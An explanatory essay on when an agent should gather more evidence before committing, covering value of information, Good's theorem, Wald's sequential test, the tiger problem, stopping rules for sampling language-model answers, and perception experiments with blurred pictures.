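# When an Agent Should Gather More Observations Before Committing to an Interpretation

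## The choice between deciding now and looking again

An agent with partial evidence, such as a driver, a doctor, a robot or a computer program, can usually gather more before acting. Decision theory, the study of choice under uncertainty, treats gathering evidence as a choice like any other, weighing its expected benefit against the time and resources it takes. Philosophers, statisticians and economists worked out the central results between the 1920s and the 1960s. Engineers later applied them to medical expert systems and robots. Researchers now apply them to AI agents that run on language models and must either act on an incomplete request or ask about it.

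### A dark shape on the road

A simple example illustrates most of the theory. A driver sees a dark shape on the road ahead that is either a hole or a shadow. These are the two hypotheses, or interpretations. Similar shapes have turned out to be holes three times in ten, so the driver's belief is a probability of 0.3 for "hole" and 0.7 for "shadow". Driving over a hole carries a loss of 100, driving over a shadow carries no loss, and a detour carries a loss of 20 whatever the shape is.

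Driving on has an expected loss of 0.3 × 100 = 30, while the detour has a certain loss of 20. So the driver should take the detour, even though the shape is probably a shadow. An agent commits when it acts on one hypothesis and stops gathering evidence about it, and the best hypothesis to act on may not be the more likely one. The two options would have equal expected losses if the probability were 0.2 instead of 0.3. *An Approximate Nonmyopic Computation for Value of Information* (Heckerman, Horvitz and Middleton, 2013; first presented in 1991) gives the general rule that a precaution is worth taking when the probability that it is needed exceeds C/(C + B), where C is the loss from taking it needlessly (20 on this road) and B is the net reduction in loss when it is needed (80).

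Suppose the driver could learn the truth before choosing. Three times in ten, the driver would learn that there is a hole and detour, at a loss of 20. Otherwise the driver would go straight on and lose nothing. The expected loss falls from 20 to 6, and the difference, 14, is the value of perfect information. No real observation can be worth more than this. Fletcher and Stevenson (2026), in *Decision-Theoretic Stopping Rules for Document Screening*, use it to decide when a patent examiner should stop reading search results. The examiner should stop if even certainty would be worth less than the effort of reading another document.

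Real looks are imperfect. Let the driver slow down for a closer look that gives the correct result 90% of the time, whichever hypothesis is true. Bayes' rule gives the new belief:

P(hole | result) = P(result | hole) × P(hole) / P(result)

A "shadow" result has probability 0.3 × 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.66, and after it the probability of a hole is 0.03/0.66, or about 0.05. The driver then goes straight on, at an expected loss of about 4.5. A "hole" result, with probability 0.34, raises the probability of a hole to 0.79, and the driver detours at a loss of 20. The expected loss averaged over both results is 9.8, so the closer look reduces it by 20 − 9.8 = 10.2, before counting any loss from slowing down. If slowing down adds a loss of 3, a driver who detours without looking has committed prematurely. Detouring was the best action on the evidence in hand, but looking first would have lowered the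 expected loss from 20 to 12.8.

### Looks that cannot change the choice

In fog, the same look might be right only 60% of the time. A "hole" result then raises the probability of a hole from 0.3 to 0.39, and a "shadow" result lowers it to 0.22. Both are above the break-even point of 0.2, so the driver detours either way and gains nothing by looking.

The usual measure of how much information a look yields is expected information gain, the expected reduction in uncertainty. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The foggy look has a small positive gain but no value, because only the value of information depends on the decision. Uncertainty in bits is greatest when hole and shadow are equally likely, but perfect information is then worth only 10. It is worth most, 16, at a belief of 0.2, where the choice between driving on and detouring is closest.

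| Observation | Expected information gain (bits) | Expected loss afterwards | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| One 60% look | 0.02 | 20 | 0 |
| Two 60% looks | 0.05 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| One 90% look | 0.46 | 9.8 | 10.2 |
| Perfect information | 0.88 | 6 | 14 |

The distinction matters in practice because irrelevant facts can sound important. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave language-model agents 43 planning tasks in which an operator knew facts missing from the records. An optimization program computed which of those facts could change the best plan. Many of these had a "twin", a similarly worded fact that changed nothing. In one task, vehicle 1's 10:00 return deadline affects which plan is best, but vehicle 2's 10:40 deadline does not. Of the four current models tested, one asked almost nothing. The other three showed only a slight preference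 for the facts that mattered, uncovering 39–52% of them and 32–41% of the twins.

If their errors are independent, two foggy looks together have value even though neither has any alone. There is a 0.3 probability that both give "shadow", and the probability of a hole then drops to 0.16, low enough to drive on at an expected loss of 16. That saves 4 in those cases, or 1.2 on average.

An agent that evaluates one look at a time will miss the value of looking twice. Suppose each look reduces the agent's score by 0.7. The first look gains nothing by itself, so the agent commits without looking. A better plan is to look once, and to look again only if the first result is "shadow". On average, this plan gains 1.2 and loses about 1.08, which leaves a small net gain. Tang and colleagues' tasks contain the same pattern. A 25-minute limit on passengers' rides makes no difference to an agent that knows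 only the records. But once the agent knows the other hidden facts, not knowing the limit can leave even its safest plan 14% worse than the best one.

An agent may take the one-step shortcut of evaluating each test on its own because the number of possible sequences grows exponentially with the number of tests. Heckerman and colleagues propose a compromise for cases where no single test has positive net value. The agent ranks the tests by net value, then evaluates the best two together, the best three, and so on. If any of these sets has positive net value, the agent performs the top-ranked test and recalculates. How much the one-step shortcut harms decisions depends on the problem, and they cite a 1968 study in which it did not significantly reduce the accuracy of a program for diagnosing congenital heart disease. The shortcut remains common. In *Value of Information* (2026), Dong, Hu and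 colleagues look one question ahead when their agent chooses between asking and acting, and *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) likewise assumes that an assistant acts immediately after one answer.

Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz pointed out in a 1984 paper that information need not show diminishing returns, as Whitmeyer (2024) recounts in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*. In the road example, a single look has no value until its accuracy passes about 63%, after which each further percentage point adds 0.38. The exception is an agent exactly at the break-even belief, for whom, as *Free Information Acquisition* (2023) notes, even a weak signal can tip the choice. Spreading looks thinly can therefore waste them. When many identical alternatives share a fixed budget of measurements, it is often better to ignore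 some completely and measure the rest properly, as Frazier and Powell find in *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*.

### Good's theorem

The foggy look was worthless, but it did no harm. In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved more generally that a free observation never lowers a rational agent's expected utility. Utility is the value the agent places on outcomes (the losses above with the sign reversed). Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea to an earlier unpublished note by the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson.

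The proof needs only a graph of the best action's utility against p, the probability of a hole. Driving on has utility −100p, a sloping straight line, and the detour has utility −20, a level one. The agent chooses the action with the higher line, so the curve of achievable utility falls until p = 0.2 and then runs flat. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) describes the same construction with three actions. A curve that follows the highest of several straight lines is convex, meaning that a chord between any two of its points lies on or above it.

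A look replaces the present belief with one of several possible later beliefs, whose probability-weighted average must equal the present belief. For the foggy look, 0.46 × 0.39 + 0.54 × 0.22 ≈ 0.3. Expected utility after the look is therefore the point on the chord directly above p = 0.3, and the theorem follows because a chord never passes below the curve. The same argument works with more than two possible results. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, states it in one line of algebra: the maximum of an average is never greater than the average of the maxima.

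The picture also shows why the foggy look has zero value. Both beliefs the agent could hold after it lie over the flat part of the curve, where the chord and the curve coincide. A look has value only if at least one of its results would make the agent prefer a different action.

Good's guarantee holds in expectation, so a look can still make a particular outcome worse. The 90% look gives a false "shadow" for a real hole 3% of the time, and then a driver who would otherwise have detoured loses 100. The theorem also requires that looking be free, that it not alter the facts on which success depends, and that the agent update by Bayes' rule and be certain that it will. *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, spells out that a free look uses up no time or opportunity and no money, so the theorem doesn't cover a car that keeps rolling towards the shape while the driver peers at it.

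Philosophers have found counterexamples by relaxing these conditions. Schwarz describes a reader who would enjoy a crime novel less after learning who the villain is. Ahmed and Salow imagine a clock with one hand and sixty unmarked positions, which an observer can read only to within one position. If the hand is at 53, the observer can rule out everything except 52, 53 and 54, and so becomes two-thirds confident that the number is even when it is odd. Looking favors the wrong answer at every position, so anyone about to bet on odd or even would do better not to look. The example depends on a disputed claim about perception, that the observer cannot infer the middle number from the range she is left with. *Can free evidence be bad?* extends the list to agents with imprecise beliefs.

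Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* examines the most serious exception in practice, which is that an agent unsure whether it will update correctly can be right to refuse free information. Suppose the driver in the road example mistakes the foggy look, which is 60% accurate, for one that is 90% accurate. After a "shadow" result, the driver puts the probability of a hole at 0.05 and drives on, when the correct probability is 0.22. Looking then leads to an average loss of 21.2, worse than the 20 for detouring without looking, even though the driver expected the look to be worth 10.2.

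### Uncertainty, underdetermination and confident error

More observations reduce only some kinds of uncertainty. The driver at 0.3 with a 90% look available has uncertainty that another observation can reduce, so the remaining question is whether the look is worth taking. Stopping rules are designed for this situation. An agent uses them to decide, from the evidence so far, whether to keep looking or commit.

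If the driver's camera registers only brightness, and holes and shadows are equally dark, every picture is equally probable under both hypotheses. Bayes' rule then leaves the belief at 0.3, however many pictures the driver takes. This is called underdetermination, which means that the available data fit two or more hypotheses that call for different answers. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) uses the example of a Rubik's Cube that an agent can view from one side only. The agent cannot work out the colours on the hidden faces by reasoning about the visible one. A milder form of the problem occurs when a second look repeats the errors of the first, as it would through the same smear on the windscreen, and the pair of foggy looks is then worth nothing again.

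Whether a question stays underdetermined depends on which observations the agent can make. The driver, for example, could get out and poke the shape with a stick. Liu and colleagues note more generally that a value-of-information calculation ranks the observations available to an agent but cannot add one that the designer left out.

Confident error is harder to deal with because the agent has no sign of it. Suppose there is a hole, but the driver gives it a probability of 0.01. By the driver's own figures, perfect information is worth only 0.8, so a look that lowers the payoff by 1 seems a waste. The driver has calculated correctly from a badly wrong belief, and no stopping rule that takes that belief as its input will correct it.

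Checking calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and how often the statement is true, can expose such errors when they are habitual. The driver who overrates the foggy look claims to be 95% sure of a shadow and is right 78% of the time. A record of past cases would show that gap, but not which cases were mistaken. Good calibration is also not enough, because a driver can achieve it without learning anything about any particular shape. If three in ten dark shapes on the road are holes, a driver who gives every shape a 0.3 probability of being a hole is perfectly calibrated.

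### Active perception and the four options

In robotics this problem is called active perception. In *Active Perception* (1988), Ruzena Bajcsy complained that machine vision research mostly analysed passively acquired images, whereas people move their heads, refocus and change position: "We do not just see, we look." She defined active sensing as a problem of controlling how data are acquired, using strategies that depend on the current state of their interpretation, which excludes a camera that sweeps back and forth on a timer. Active sensing does not require special hardware. In *Active Perception and Exploratory Robotics* (1989), Bajcsy counts an ordinary camera as active if the system changes its settings purposefully, and she uses models of the system's errors to determine whether it needs more data and has the resources to collect them.

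*Revisiting Active Perception* (Bajcsy, Aloimonos and Tsotsos, 2016) later defined an active perceiver as one that knows why it wishes to sense, and then chooses what to perceive and how, when and where to do so. Sensing can include touching. Bajcsy's 1989 report held that vision alone cannot generally determine whether two objects in a pile will separate, so the robot had an arm to push them.

An agent in the driver's position can commit or look. If somebody else knows the answer, it can also ask, which is a way of looking that takes effort largely from the other person. In Dong and colleagues' method, the agent subtracts that effort from the value of each candidate question, asks the best one if the result is positive, and otherwise commits. With GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the agents, this matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 test conditions. But answers can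 be as incomplete as any other observation. When the people in Tang and colleagues' study received a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it.

The remaining option is to abstain because the evidence does not support any answer. Abstaining makes sense when the best available answer has a higher expected loss than no answer, which depends on how heavily the agent's user or examiner penalizes silence. An agent can more often abstain from answering than from acting. A driver approaching the shape has to go over it or around it, but if the car also keeps a map of road damage for other drivers, it can take the detour and leave that spot on the map blank.

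## Two hypotheses and a price for each look: the sequential test

The driver had at most two looks at the dark shape. An agent that can look as often as it likes must decide after every look whether to commit or look again. In the 1940s the statistician Abraham Wald worked out the sequential probability ratio test, a rule for when to stop looking and choose between two hypotheses.

### A captain's objection

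During the Second World War, Milton Friedman and W. Allen Wallis worked for the US government's Statistical Research Group at Columbia University. The Navy compared two projectile designs by firing them in pairs. The standard method fixed the number of firings in advance. A statistician might ask for 1,000 pairs, then call design A superior if it won more than 53% of them and design B superior if A won fewer than 47%. Captain Garret Schuyler objected that this could be wasteful, since a seasoned ordnance officer would often see within a few hundred rounds that one design was plainly better. Friedman and Wallis made some progress on the problem, got stuck and told Wald about it, according to the QuantEcon lecture *A Problem that Stumped Milton Friedman*.

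The government at first restricted Wald's report, which he published in June 1945 as *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses*. Alan Turing had independently developed a similar method at Bletchley Park for judging whether two German Enigma messages belonged together, and that work stayed secret until the early 1980s.

### The running likelihood ratio

Wald's test needs two hypotheses, H₀ and H₁, each of which assigns a definite probability to every possible observation. After each look, the agent divides the probability of the result under H₁ by its probability under H₀. The likelihood ratio is the product of these numbers so far. It starts at 1, rises when the results favor H₁ and falls when they favor H₀. By Bayes' rule, the agent's odds on H₁ are its starting odds multiplied by this ratio.

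The agent also chooses two error rates: α, the probability of accepting H₁ when H₀ is true, and β, the probability of accepting H₀ when H₁ is true. It then keeps looking for as long as

β/(1 − α) < likelihood ratio < (1 − β)/α

and accepts H₁ at the upper boundary or H₀ at the lower one.

Let A be the upper boundary. Any sequence of results that ends at or above A is at least A times as probable under H₁ as under H₀. Summing over all such sequences shows that the probability of accepting H₁ when it is true (1 − β) is at least A times the probability of accepting it when it is false (α). So A can be no larger than (1 − β)/α, and Wald recommended using that value. The lower boundary follows in the same way.

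Suppose the driver could take any number of independent looks, each 70% accurate, and wanted both error rates to be 5%. The boundaries are 0.95/0.05 = 19 and 1/19. A "hole" result multiplies the ratio by 0.7/0.3, or about 2.33, and a "shadow" result divides it by the same amount. Opposite results cancel, so only the lead of one result over the other matters. A lead of three gives a ratio of 12.7, which is below 19, so the driver stops at a lead of four, which gives 29.6.

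A score of 12–8 is therefore exactly as convincing as 4–0, even though it looks closer. When the accuracy of the looks is treated as known, eight "hole" results cancel eight "shadow" results, and four remain.

If the two hypotheses start out equally likely, the belief at stopping is 29.6/30.6, or 96.7%, and the error rate is about 3.3%. This is below the 5% target because the ratio jumps from 12.7 to 29.6 without landing on 19. The effect is larger in a QuantEcon simulation with very informative observations. The targets were 5% and 10%, the actual error rates were 1.2% and 2.2%, and the test took 1.59 observations on average.

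Each look moves the lead towards the truth by 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. The test ends with a lead of four, in the right direction 96.7% of the time and in the wrong direction 3.3% of the time, so the final lead towards the truth averages 3.74. The average number of looks is therefore 3.74 / 0.4, or about 9.3.

A driver who had to fix the number of looks in advance and go with the majority would need 19 for the same error rate. The sequential test needs half as many on average because it stops early when the results are lopsided. A quarter of the time it ends after four looks, but about 7% of runs go past 19.

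The saving grows as the error target becomes stricter. Stopping at a lead of eight cuts the error rate to 0.11% and takes 20 looks on average, while a fixed sample needs 53. In *Sequential Sampling for Binary Classification*, Li, Liang and colleagues (2026) study agents that put a yes-or-no question to several language models under strict error limits. They prove that when each answer is weakly informative, the best fixed plan costs four times as much as the best sequential one. In *The relative efficiency of sequential tests*, Doerks, Ekström and Wang (2026) derive bounds on the average saving when evidence arrives as a continuous noisy drift instead of in separate looks.

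### Why no other test needs fewer looks

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948) proved in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test* that any test whose two error rates are no higher than those of Wald's test needs at least as many looks on average, both when H₀ is true and when H₁ is true. This includes tests whose boundaries narrow as the looks mount up. Accepting a higher average under one hypothesis does not allow a lower average than Wald's under the other.

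The theorem requires two completely specified hypotheses and looks that are independent draws from the same distribution. It concerns averages, so an agent with a hard limit on the number of looks may prefer a different rule. It also doesn't cover cases where neither hypothesis is true or where the agent is wrong about the accuracy of its looks.

Suppose the fog is so thick that each look is no better than a coin toss, but the driver still assumes 70% accuracy. The question is now underdetermined, yet the lead still reaches four, after 16 looks on average. The driver then commits with 96.7% confidence to an answer that is no better than a guess. A long, evenly split record would hint that something is wrong, but the test uses only the lead. To guard against this, an agent has to check its assumed accuracy against past cases. Conformal prediction, which some of the robots discussed later use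 to decide when to stop, is based on the same idea.

### The tiger problem

Wald's test takes the error rates as given, but an agent that knows the penalties for mistakes and for each look can work out how much error to accept. The standard teaching example is the tiger problem, which Leslie Kaelbling, Michael Littman and Anthony Cassandra published in 1998. An agent faces two doors, one hiding a tiger and the other a reward. Opening the door with the reward earns 10 points, and opening the tiger's door loses 100. The agent can also listen, which loses 1 point and correctly identifies the tiger's door 85% of the time.

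In a simple version, the problem ends when the agent opens a door, and later payoffs are not discounted. The two doors start out equally likely, so opening one immediately returns 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 100 = −45 on average. Each listen changes the odds by a factor of 0.85/0.15, or about 5.67. The agent only has to decide how large a lead to wait for before opening a door.

| Lead required | Probability of opening the tiger's door | Average number of listens | Average return |
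|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 | −45 |
| 1 | 15% | 1 | −7.5 |
| 2 | 3.0% | 2.7 | 4.0 |
| 3 | 0.5% | 4.2 | 5.2 |
| 4 | 0.1% | 5.7 | 4.2 |

The best policy waits for a lead of three. An agent that acts on a lead of one is right 85% of the time but still loses heavily on average, because the penalty for meeting the tiger is ten times the reward. An agent that waits for a lead of four almost never meets the tiger, but the extra listening lowers its return by about 1.5 to avoid an expected loss of about 0.5. Acting too early is a much worse mistake here than waiting too long. Compared with waiting for a lead of three, stopping at one lowers the expected return by 12.7, while waiting for four lowers it by 1.0.

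There is a way to find the best policy without trying every lead. Let b be the probability that the reward is behind the left door, and let V(b) be the average return from that point on if the agent chooses well. Then

V(b) = max{ 10b − 100(1 − b), 10(1 − b) − 100b, −1 + E[V(b′)] }

The terms in brackets are the returns from opening the left door, opening the right door, and listening once more. In the last term, b′ is the belief after the next sound, and E averages over what that sound might be. This is a Bellman equation, named after Richard Bellman, who developed dynamic programming in the 1950s. V appears on both sides because the value of listening depends on how well the agent will choose afterwards. A computer can solve the equation by starting with a guess for V, substituting it into the right-hand side to get a better one, and repeating until V barely changes.

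The agent uses the solution to compare its options at its current belief. At a lead of two, opening the favored door returns 6.7 on average, while listening once more and then following the solution returns 7.8, so the agent should listen. At a lead of three, opening returns 9.4 and listening returns 8.6, so it should open. An agent using the one-step shortcut described earlier would open the door at a lead of two.

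QuantEcon's *A Bayesian Formulation of Friedman and Wald's Problem* works through the general case. Let L₀ and L₁ be the losses from wrongly accepting H₀ and H₁, and let c be the cost of a look. The solution always sets two thresholds on the belief, and the agent looks again while its belief lies between them. In the lecture's example, where both losses are 25 and c is 1.25, the thresholds are 0.26 and 0.79. Doubling c makes the agent stop sooner and err more often. If c is at least L₀L₁/(L₀ + L₁), the agent should never look. With the road example's losses of 80 and 20, the formula gives 16, which is the most that perfect information could be worth to the driver.

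The thresholds stay the same no matter how many looks the agent has taken. An agent that has listened ten times without reaching a lead of three should listen again, just as it would have at the start, because it can't recover what it has spent and only its current belief matters for the next choice. Fixed thresholds also make the rule identical to Wald's test, since a threshold on the belief is a threshold on the likelihood ratio. Wald and Wolfowitz used this connection in their proof by showing that every sequential probability ratio test is the best policy for some set of losses and some cost per look.

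### How often a sound belief should be overturned

One in twenty of a well-calibrated agent's 95% beliefs is false. If the agent keeps gathering observations after reaching 95%, the new evidence should overturn some of those beliefs. If further evidence never overturned any of its 95% beliefs, the agent would be underconfident.

The likelihood ratio also limits how often evidence can mislead. If a hypothesis is false, the probability that its likelihood ratio against the truth ever reaches 19 is at most 1/19, however many looks the agent takes. Suppose each look is 70% accurate, as before, and there is no hole. The next look multiplies the ratio in favor of "hole" by 7/3 with probability 0.3 and by 3/7 with probability 0.7. On average it multiplies the ratio by 0.7 + 0.3 = 1, so the average ratio stays at 1 however long the looking continues, even if the driver stops on first reaching 19.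 If more than one run in 19 reached that ratio, those runs alone would pull the average above 1. The same reasoning works for any two hypotheses and any ratio. For a lead of four, the limit is 1/29.6, or 3.4%.

Many familiar statistical procedures lack this protection. A researcher who runs an ordinary 5% significance test after every new observation, and stops at the first significant result, will eventually reject even a true hypothesis if they keep collecting data.

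A likelihood ratio of 19 raises belief in a hypothesis to 95% only if the two hypotheses started out equally likely. If the favored hypothesis started at 1%, the same evidence raises it only to 16%. The limit of 1/19 also applies to each false hypothesis separately, so an agent that tracks a hundred of them could see about five reach 19 by chance.

A belief may have been right even if the agent later loses confidence in it. A driver with a lead of four is 96.7% confident in the hole (or the shadow). If the driver kept looking indefinitely, the lead would at some point return to zero in about 6.5% of cases. At zero the hypotheses are equally likely again, so in half of those cases the original belief was true and the later looks were misleading. One reversal is weak evidence that the agent was careless at the start. A record in which 95% beliefs are wrong far more often than one time in twenty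 would be much stronger evidence.

### Looks that share an error

Everything so far depends on multiplying the likelihood ratios together, which is correct only if the looks are independent given whichever hypothesis is true. Looks through the same smeared windscreen are not independent, because the same smear can distort all of them.

Suppose that half the time a new look repeats the previous result, and otherwise it is a fresh look with 70% accuracy. Each look is still right 70% of the time, so checking the accuracy of individual looks would not reveal the dependence between them. But agreement is now much weaker evidence. If there is a hole, a "hole" result follows another "hole" result with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.85. If there is only a shadow, the probability is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65. The second "hole" result therefore multiplies the ratio by 0.85/0.65, or about 1.3, whereas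 an independent look would have multiplied it by 2.33. A contradictory result is still as strong as evidence from an independent look, because only a fresh look can produce one.

Four "hole" results in a row should therefore raise the driver's belief from 50% to 84%. A driver who treats the looks as independent gets 97%. If that driver keeps using the lead-of-four rule, the error rate is 18%, more than five times the 3.3% the rule would give with independent looks. In the extreme case, where every look repeats the first, four looks give no more information than one, and the driver is wrong 30% of the time.

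The harm can be smaller if the agent adjusts its threshold. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, Shaikh (2026) simulated an agent that treated signals as independent when neighboring signals had a correlation of 0.6. Accuracy dropped only from 95.8% to 95.6%, and total cost rose by about 3%. But the simulation picked the best threshold separately for each condition, and a stricter threshold makes up for some overconfidence. An agent that doesn't know its signals are correlated has no reason to choose a stricter threshold.

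A better remedy is often to take the next look in a way that avoids the earlier source of error. If the driver wipes the windscreen or views the shape from another angle, the old smear cannot have caused the result, so one such look may be more informative than a dozen repeats.

### Sampling answers and calling for help

These rules have a new use in sampling answers from language models. A common way to improve a model's accuracy is to ask it the same question many times and submit the answer it gives most often. Each sample takes computing time, so it makes sense to stop once the leading answer is far enough ahead.

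*Optimal Bayesian Stopping for Efficient Inference of Consistent LLM Answers* (Huang, Ma and Zhou, 2026) derives a rule for when to stop sampling a model's answers. With only two possible answers, the agent stops once one is ahead by a set number of samples. If the model gives its most common answer 70% of the time and the agent wants 95% confidence that it has identified that answer, the required lead is four, the same as in the road example. With more possible answers, the exact calculation quickly becomes too slow, because the agent doesn't know which answer has which frequency and must consider every pairing. The paper shows that it is enough to count the leading answer, the runner-up and everything else combined. If the frequencies are known, this shortcut needs no more samples than the exact method in the limit as the required confidence approaches 100%.

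In a simulation where the favorite answer came up 50% of the time and the runner-up 20%, the rule took an average of 12.4 samples to meet a 95% accuracy target. An older rule that assumed nothing about the frequencies took 24.6. The older rule was right 99.5% of the time and the newer one 96.4%, so the older rule took some of its extra samples because it overshot the target by more.

The frequencies are not known for real questions, so Huang and colleagues estimated them from other questions in the same set. With GPT-4o mini and a 99% target, their rule used 5.1 samples per question on CommonsenseQA, a collection of everyday reasoning questions, compared with 7.6 for the older rule. Both rules gave correct answers about 86% of the time.

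The older rule found the model's most frequent answer every time in this test, but that answer was correct for only 86% of the questions. Samples from one model share its misconceptions, so drawing more of them can establish what the model tends to answer but not whether the answer is true. The 99% confidence applies only to identifying the model's most frequent answer, and a user who read it as the probability that the answer is correct would be badly misled.

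Asking a different model is one solution, though it costs more. Li and colleagues find that an agent with many models to choose from rarely needs more than two when its error limit is strict. One should be the most efficient source of evidence if the answer is yes, and the other if it is no. The agent queries the model suited to the answer that currently looks more likely, and stops when the evidence reaches a threshold, as in Wald's test.

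Shaikh considers a small model that can hand its task to a stronger one partway through writing an answer. While the small model writes, the system estimates the probability that the finished answer will be correct, using signals such as how evenly the model's probabilities are spread over possible next words. Handing over carries a penalty γ, a wrong answer carries a penalty L, and the stronger model succeeds with probability q. Once the small model has finished, it should hand over if its estimated probability of success is below q − γ/L. With q = 0.9, γ = 0.15 and L = 1, the threshold is 0.75.

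Before the end, a Bellman equation sets the threshold, which can be far lower than at the end because waiting for another word carries little penalty and may resolve the uncertainty. In simulation, a simpler rule compared handing over now with finishing alone and ignored the chance to hand over later. It handed over 62% of tasks at the first word and reached 93.4% accuracy. The Bellman policy handed over 40% of tasks in total, reached 96.0% accuracy, and used less computation.

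Shaikh also tested the idea on 257 short programming tasks, using the 1.5-billion- and 7-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5-Coder and one fixed threshold instead of the Bellman policy. The small model alone solved 62.3% of the tasks and the large one 80.9%. Handing tasks to the large model partway through the small model's attempt solved 74.7%, with slightly fewer words generated in total than by the small model alone, because the system abandoned failing attempts early. Letting the small model finish every attempt before deciding reached about the same accuracy as handing over partway, but took 41% more words than the small model alone. These totals count words from both models equally, though a word from the large model takes several times as much computation, so the real saving is smaller than it looks.

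Shared errors limit this method too. The small model failed 97 tasks, and the large one failed 43 of those, compared with about 19 if their failures had been unrelated. The estimate of success can also be wrong. When Shaikh changed the simulation so that 30% of failing attempts produced the same signals as successful ones, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The system also asked for help in only 37% of cases, down from 47%, although it needed more help.

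## Blurred pictures that come into focus

Wald's test multiplies likelihood ratios, so the order of the observations makes no difference. People watching a picture come into focus do not seem to combine evidence this way. In 1964 the psychologists Jerome Bruner and Mary Potter reported in *Science* that a very blurred first view makes a picture harder to recognize later, even when every viewer ends up seeing the same, clearer version.

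In an experiment described in *Object Recognition's Garden Path* (Rohrlich, Huang and colleagues, 2020), Bruner and Potter projected eight color slides, starting each at one of three degrees of blur and bringing it gradually into focus over about 13, 35 or 122 seconds. They always stopped at the same point, short of full focus, where most people would still fail to recognize the picture. The blurrier the picture was at the start, the less likely viewers were to identify it correctly when they then reported what they saw.

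According to *Object identification in preschool children and adults* (Bernstein, Loftus and Meltzoff, 2005), Bruner and Potter also compared the two directions. Viewers who watched a picture go from extreme to moderate blur did far worse than viewers who watched it go from moderate to extreme. Forgetting cannot explain this, since the viewers who did worse had seen the clearest image last.

An ideal observer would show no such effect. A blurred picture contains no information that the sharper version lacks, so Bayes' rule gives the same belief after the sharp version whether or not the blurred one came first. By Good's theorem, the extra looks should at worst have made no difference, so these viewers apparently did not update by Bayes' rule.

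Bruner and Potter's explanation was that viewers form a hypothesis from the blur and keep it until something in the picture plainly contradicts it. Gradual focusing makes it easy to keep a wrong hypothesis. Suppose each small improvement favors the true answer over the viewer's guess by a likelihood ratio of 1.3. Ten independent improvements would give a combined ratio of almost 14, enough to raise belief in the true answer from 50% to 93%. A viewer who checks only whether each improvement contradicts the guess, and finds that none does, never combines this evidence.

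In *Perception*, a chapter of his *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999), which the CIA published for its analysts, Richards Heuer argues that people need much less information to form an impression than to overturn one. He reports that longer exposure to a blurred picture delayed recognition, and he thinks people grow more confident in their impression the longer they look at the blur.

### How scoring can create a delay

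In *Perception as hypothesis testing*, Salthouse and Danziger (1978) doubted that the delay was real. They photocopied line drawings of objects such as a key, a saw and a sailboat through grids of paper strips, so that only part of each page showed. The sparsest version showed 4.4% of the page and the seventh showed 17.8%. Students saw some drawings for the first time in the seventh version, and saw others in three or six sparser versions first. In the second of three experiments, 24 students wrote down an answer to every version they saw.

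| Sparser versions seen first | Drawings identified by the seventh version | Success at the seventh version with drawings not yet identified |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.2% | 54.2% |
| Three | 66.0% | 26.8% |
| Six | 64.7% | 11.4% |

The middle column gives cumulative accuracy, which counts every drawing. The right-hand column gives conditional accuracy, which excludes drawings that students had already identified. Earlier looks seem very harmful by the conditional measure and slightly helpful by the cumulative one.

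Selection explains the difference. Suppose six of ten drawings are easy and four are too hard for anyone to identify at the seventh version. A viewer who sees only that version identifies the six easy ones and scores 60%. A second viewer sees sparser versions first and identifies four of the easy drawings from them. At the seventh version she identifies the other two easy ones but not the four hard ones, so her conditional score is two out of six, or 33%. Both viewers identified the same six drawings, and the second scores lower only because her earlier successes removed easy drawings from the count.

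This can mislead anyone studying how early observations affect later ones, but it probably doesn't explain Bruner and Potter's result. Their viewers answered only once, at the end, so no slide dropped out of the count beforehand. Rohrlich and colleagues also counted every picture in their main analysis. They even gave viewers credit for recognizing a picture if they later changed their minds, which made a delay harder to find.

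The way Salthouse and Danziger hid the drawings may explain why the students showed no delay. Successive grids could uncover different parts of a drawing, so the earlier versions sometimes contained information missing from the seventh. A student who combined the parts would have benefited from seeing the earlier versions, and that benefit could have hidden some interference.

Starting with a blurrier picture does not always delay recognition either. In *Age Differences in the Production and Persistence of Perceptual Hypotheses*, Dattner (1969) showed 60 men eight slides that came into focus in up to 15 steps. Each man saw half of the slides starting from the blurriest step and half starting from a later one. Starting from the blurriest step delayed recognition slightly, but not by a statistically significant amount. Yet the psychologist John Frederiksen had found a clear delay three years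 earlier with the slides from which hers were copied.

Dattner suggested several reasons for the discrepancy, including that her viewers spoke their guesses aloud while Frederiksen's wrote them on a sheet that stayed in view. The men repeated wrong guesses more often after the blurriest start, but they still recognized the pictures once these were clear enough. This doesn't fit well with the idea that clinging to a guess causes the delay.

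Bernstein and colleagues tested 48 children aged three to five and 16 adults, using drawings that they had blurred, shrunk, cropped or covered in visual noise. Some drawings became clearer in 30 steps from the most degraded version, and others started at the fifteenth most degraded version. On average, all four age groups needed a clearer picture to recognize a drawing when it had started out more degraded, whichever way the researchers had degraded it.

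The timing may have exaggerated the effect, however. To keep the total viewing time equal, the researchers showed each image for 0.6 seconds in the long series and 1.2 seconds in the short one. A viewer who took 1.2 seconds to recognize an object and respond would let two steps go by in the long series but only one in the short. Bernstein and colleagues themselves recommended repeating the experiment with equal time at each step.

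### Seeing the wrong parts together

In a 1991 study, Snodgrass and Hirshman showed people fragmented pictures, which contain only scattered pieces of an object, and told some viewers after each presentation whether their answer was right. Rohrlich and colleagues report that this feedback did not significantly reduce the delay, which suggests that viewers don't keep a wrong guess only because nothing has contradicted it.

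They propose that the first glance suggests a name and also settles which parts of the image belong together, which areas are object and which are background, and how large or far away everything is. The viewer then uses that structure to interpret later detail. Hearing that one guess is wrong doesn't help much, because the next guess starts from the same structure.

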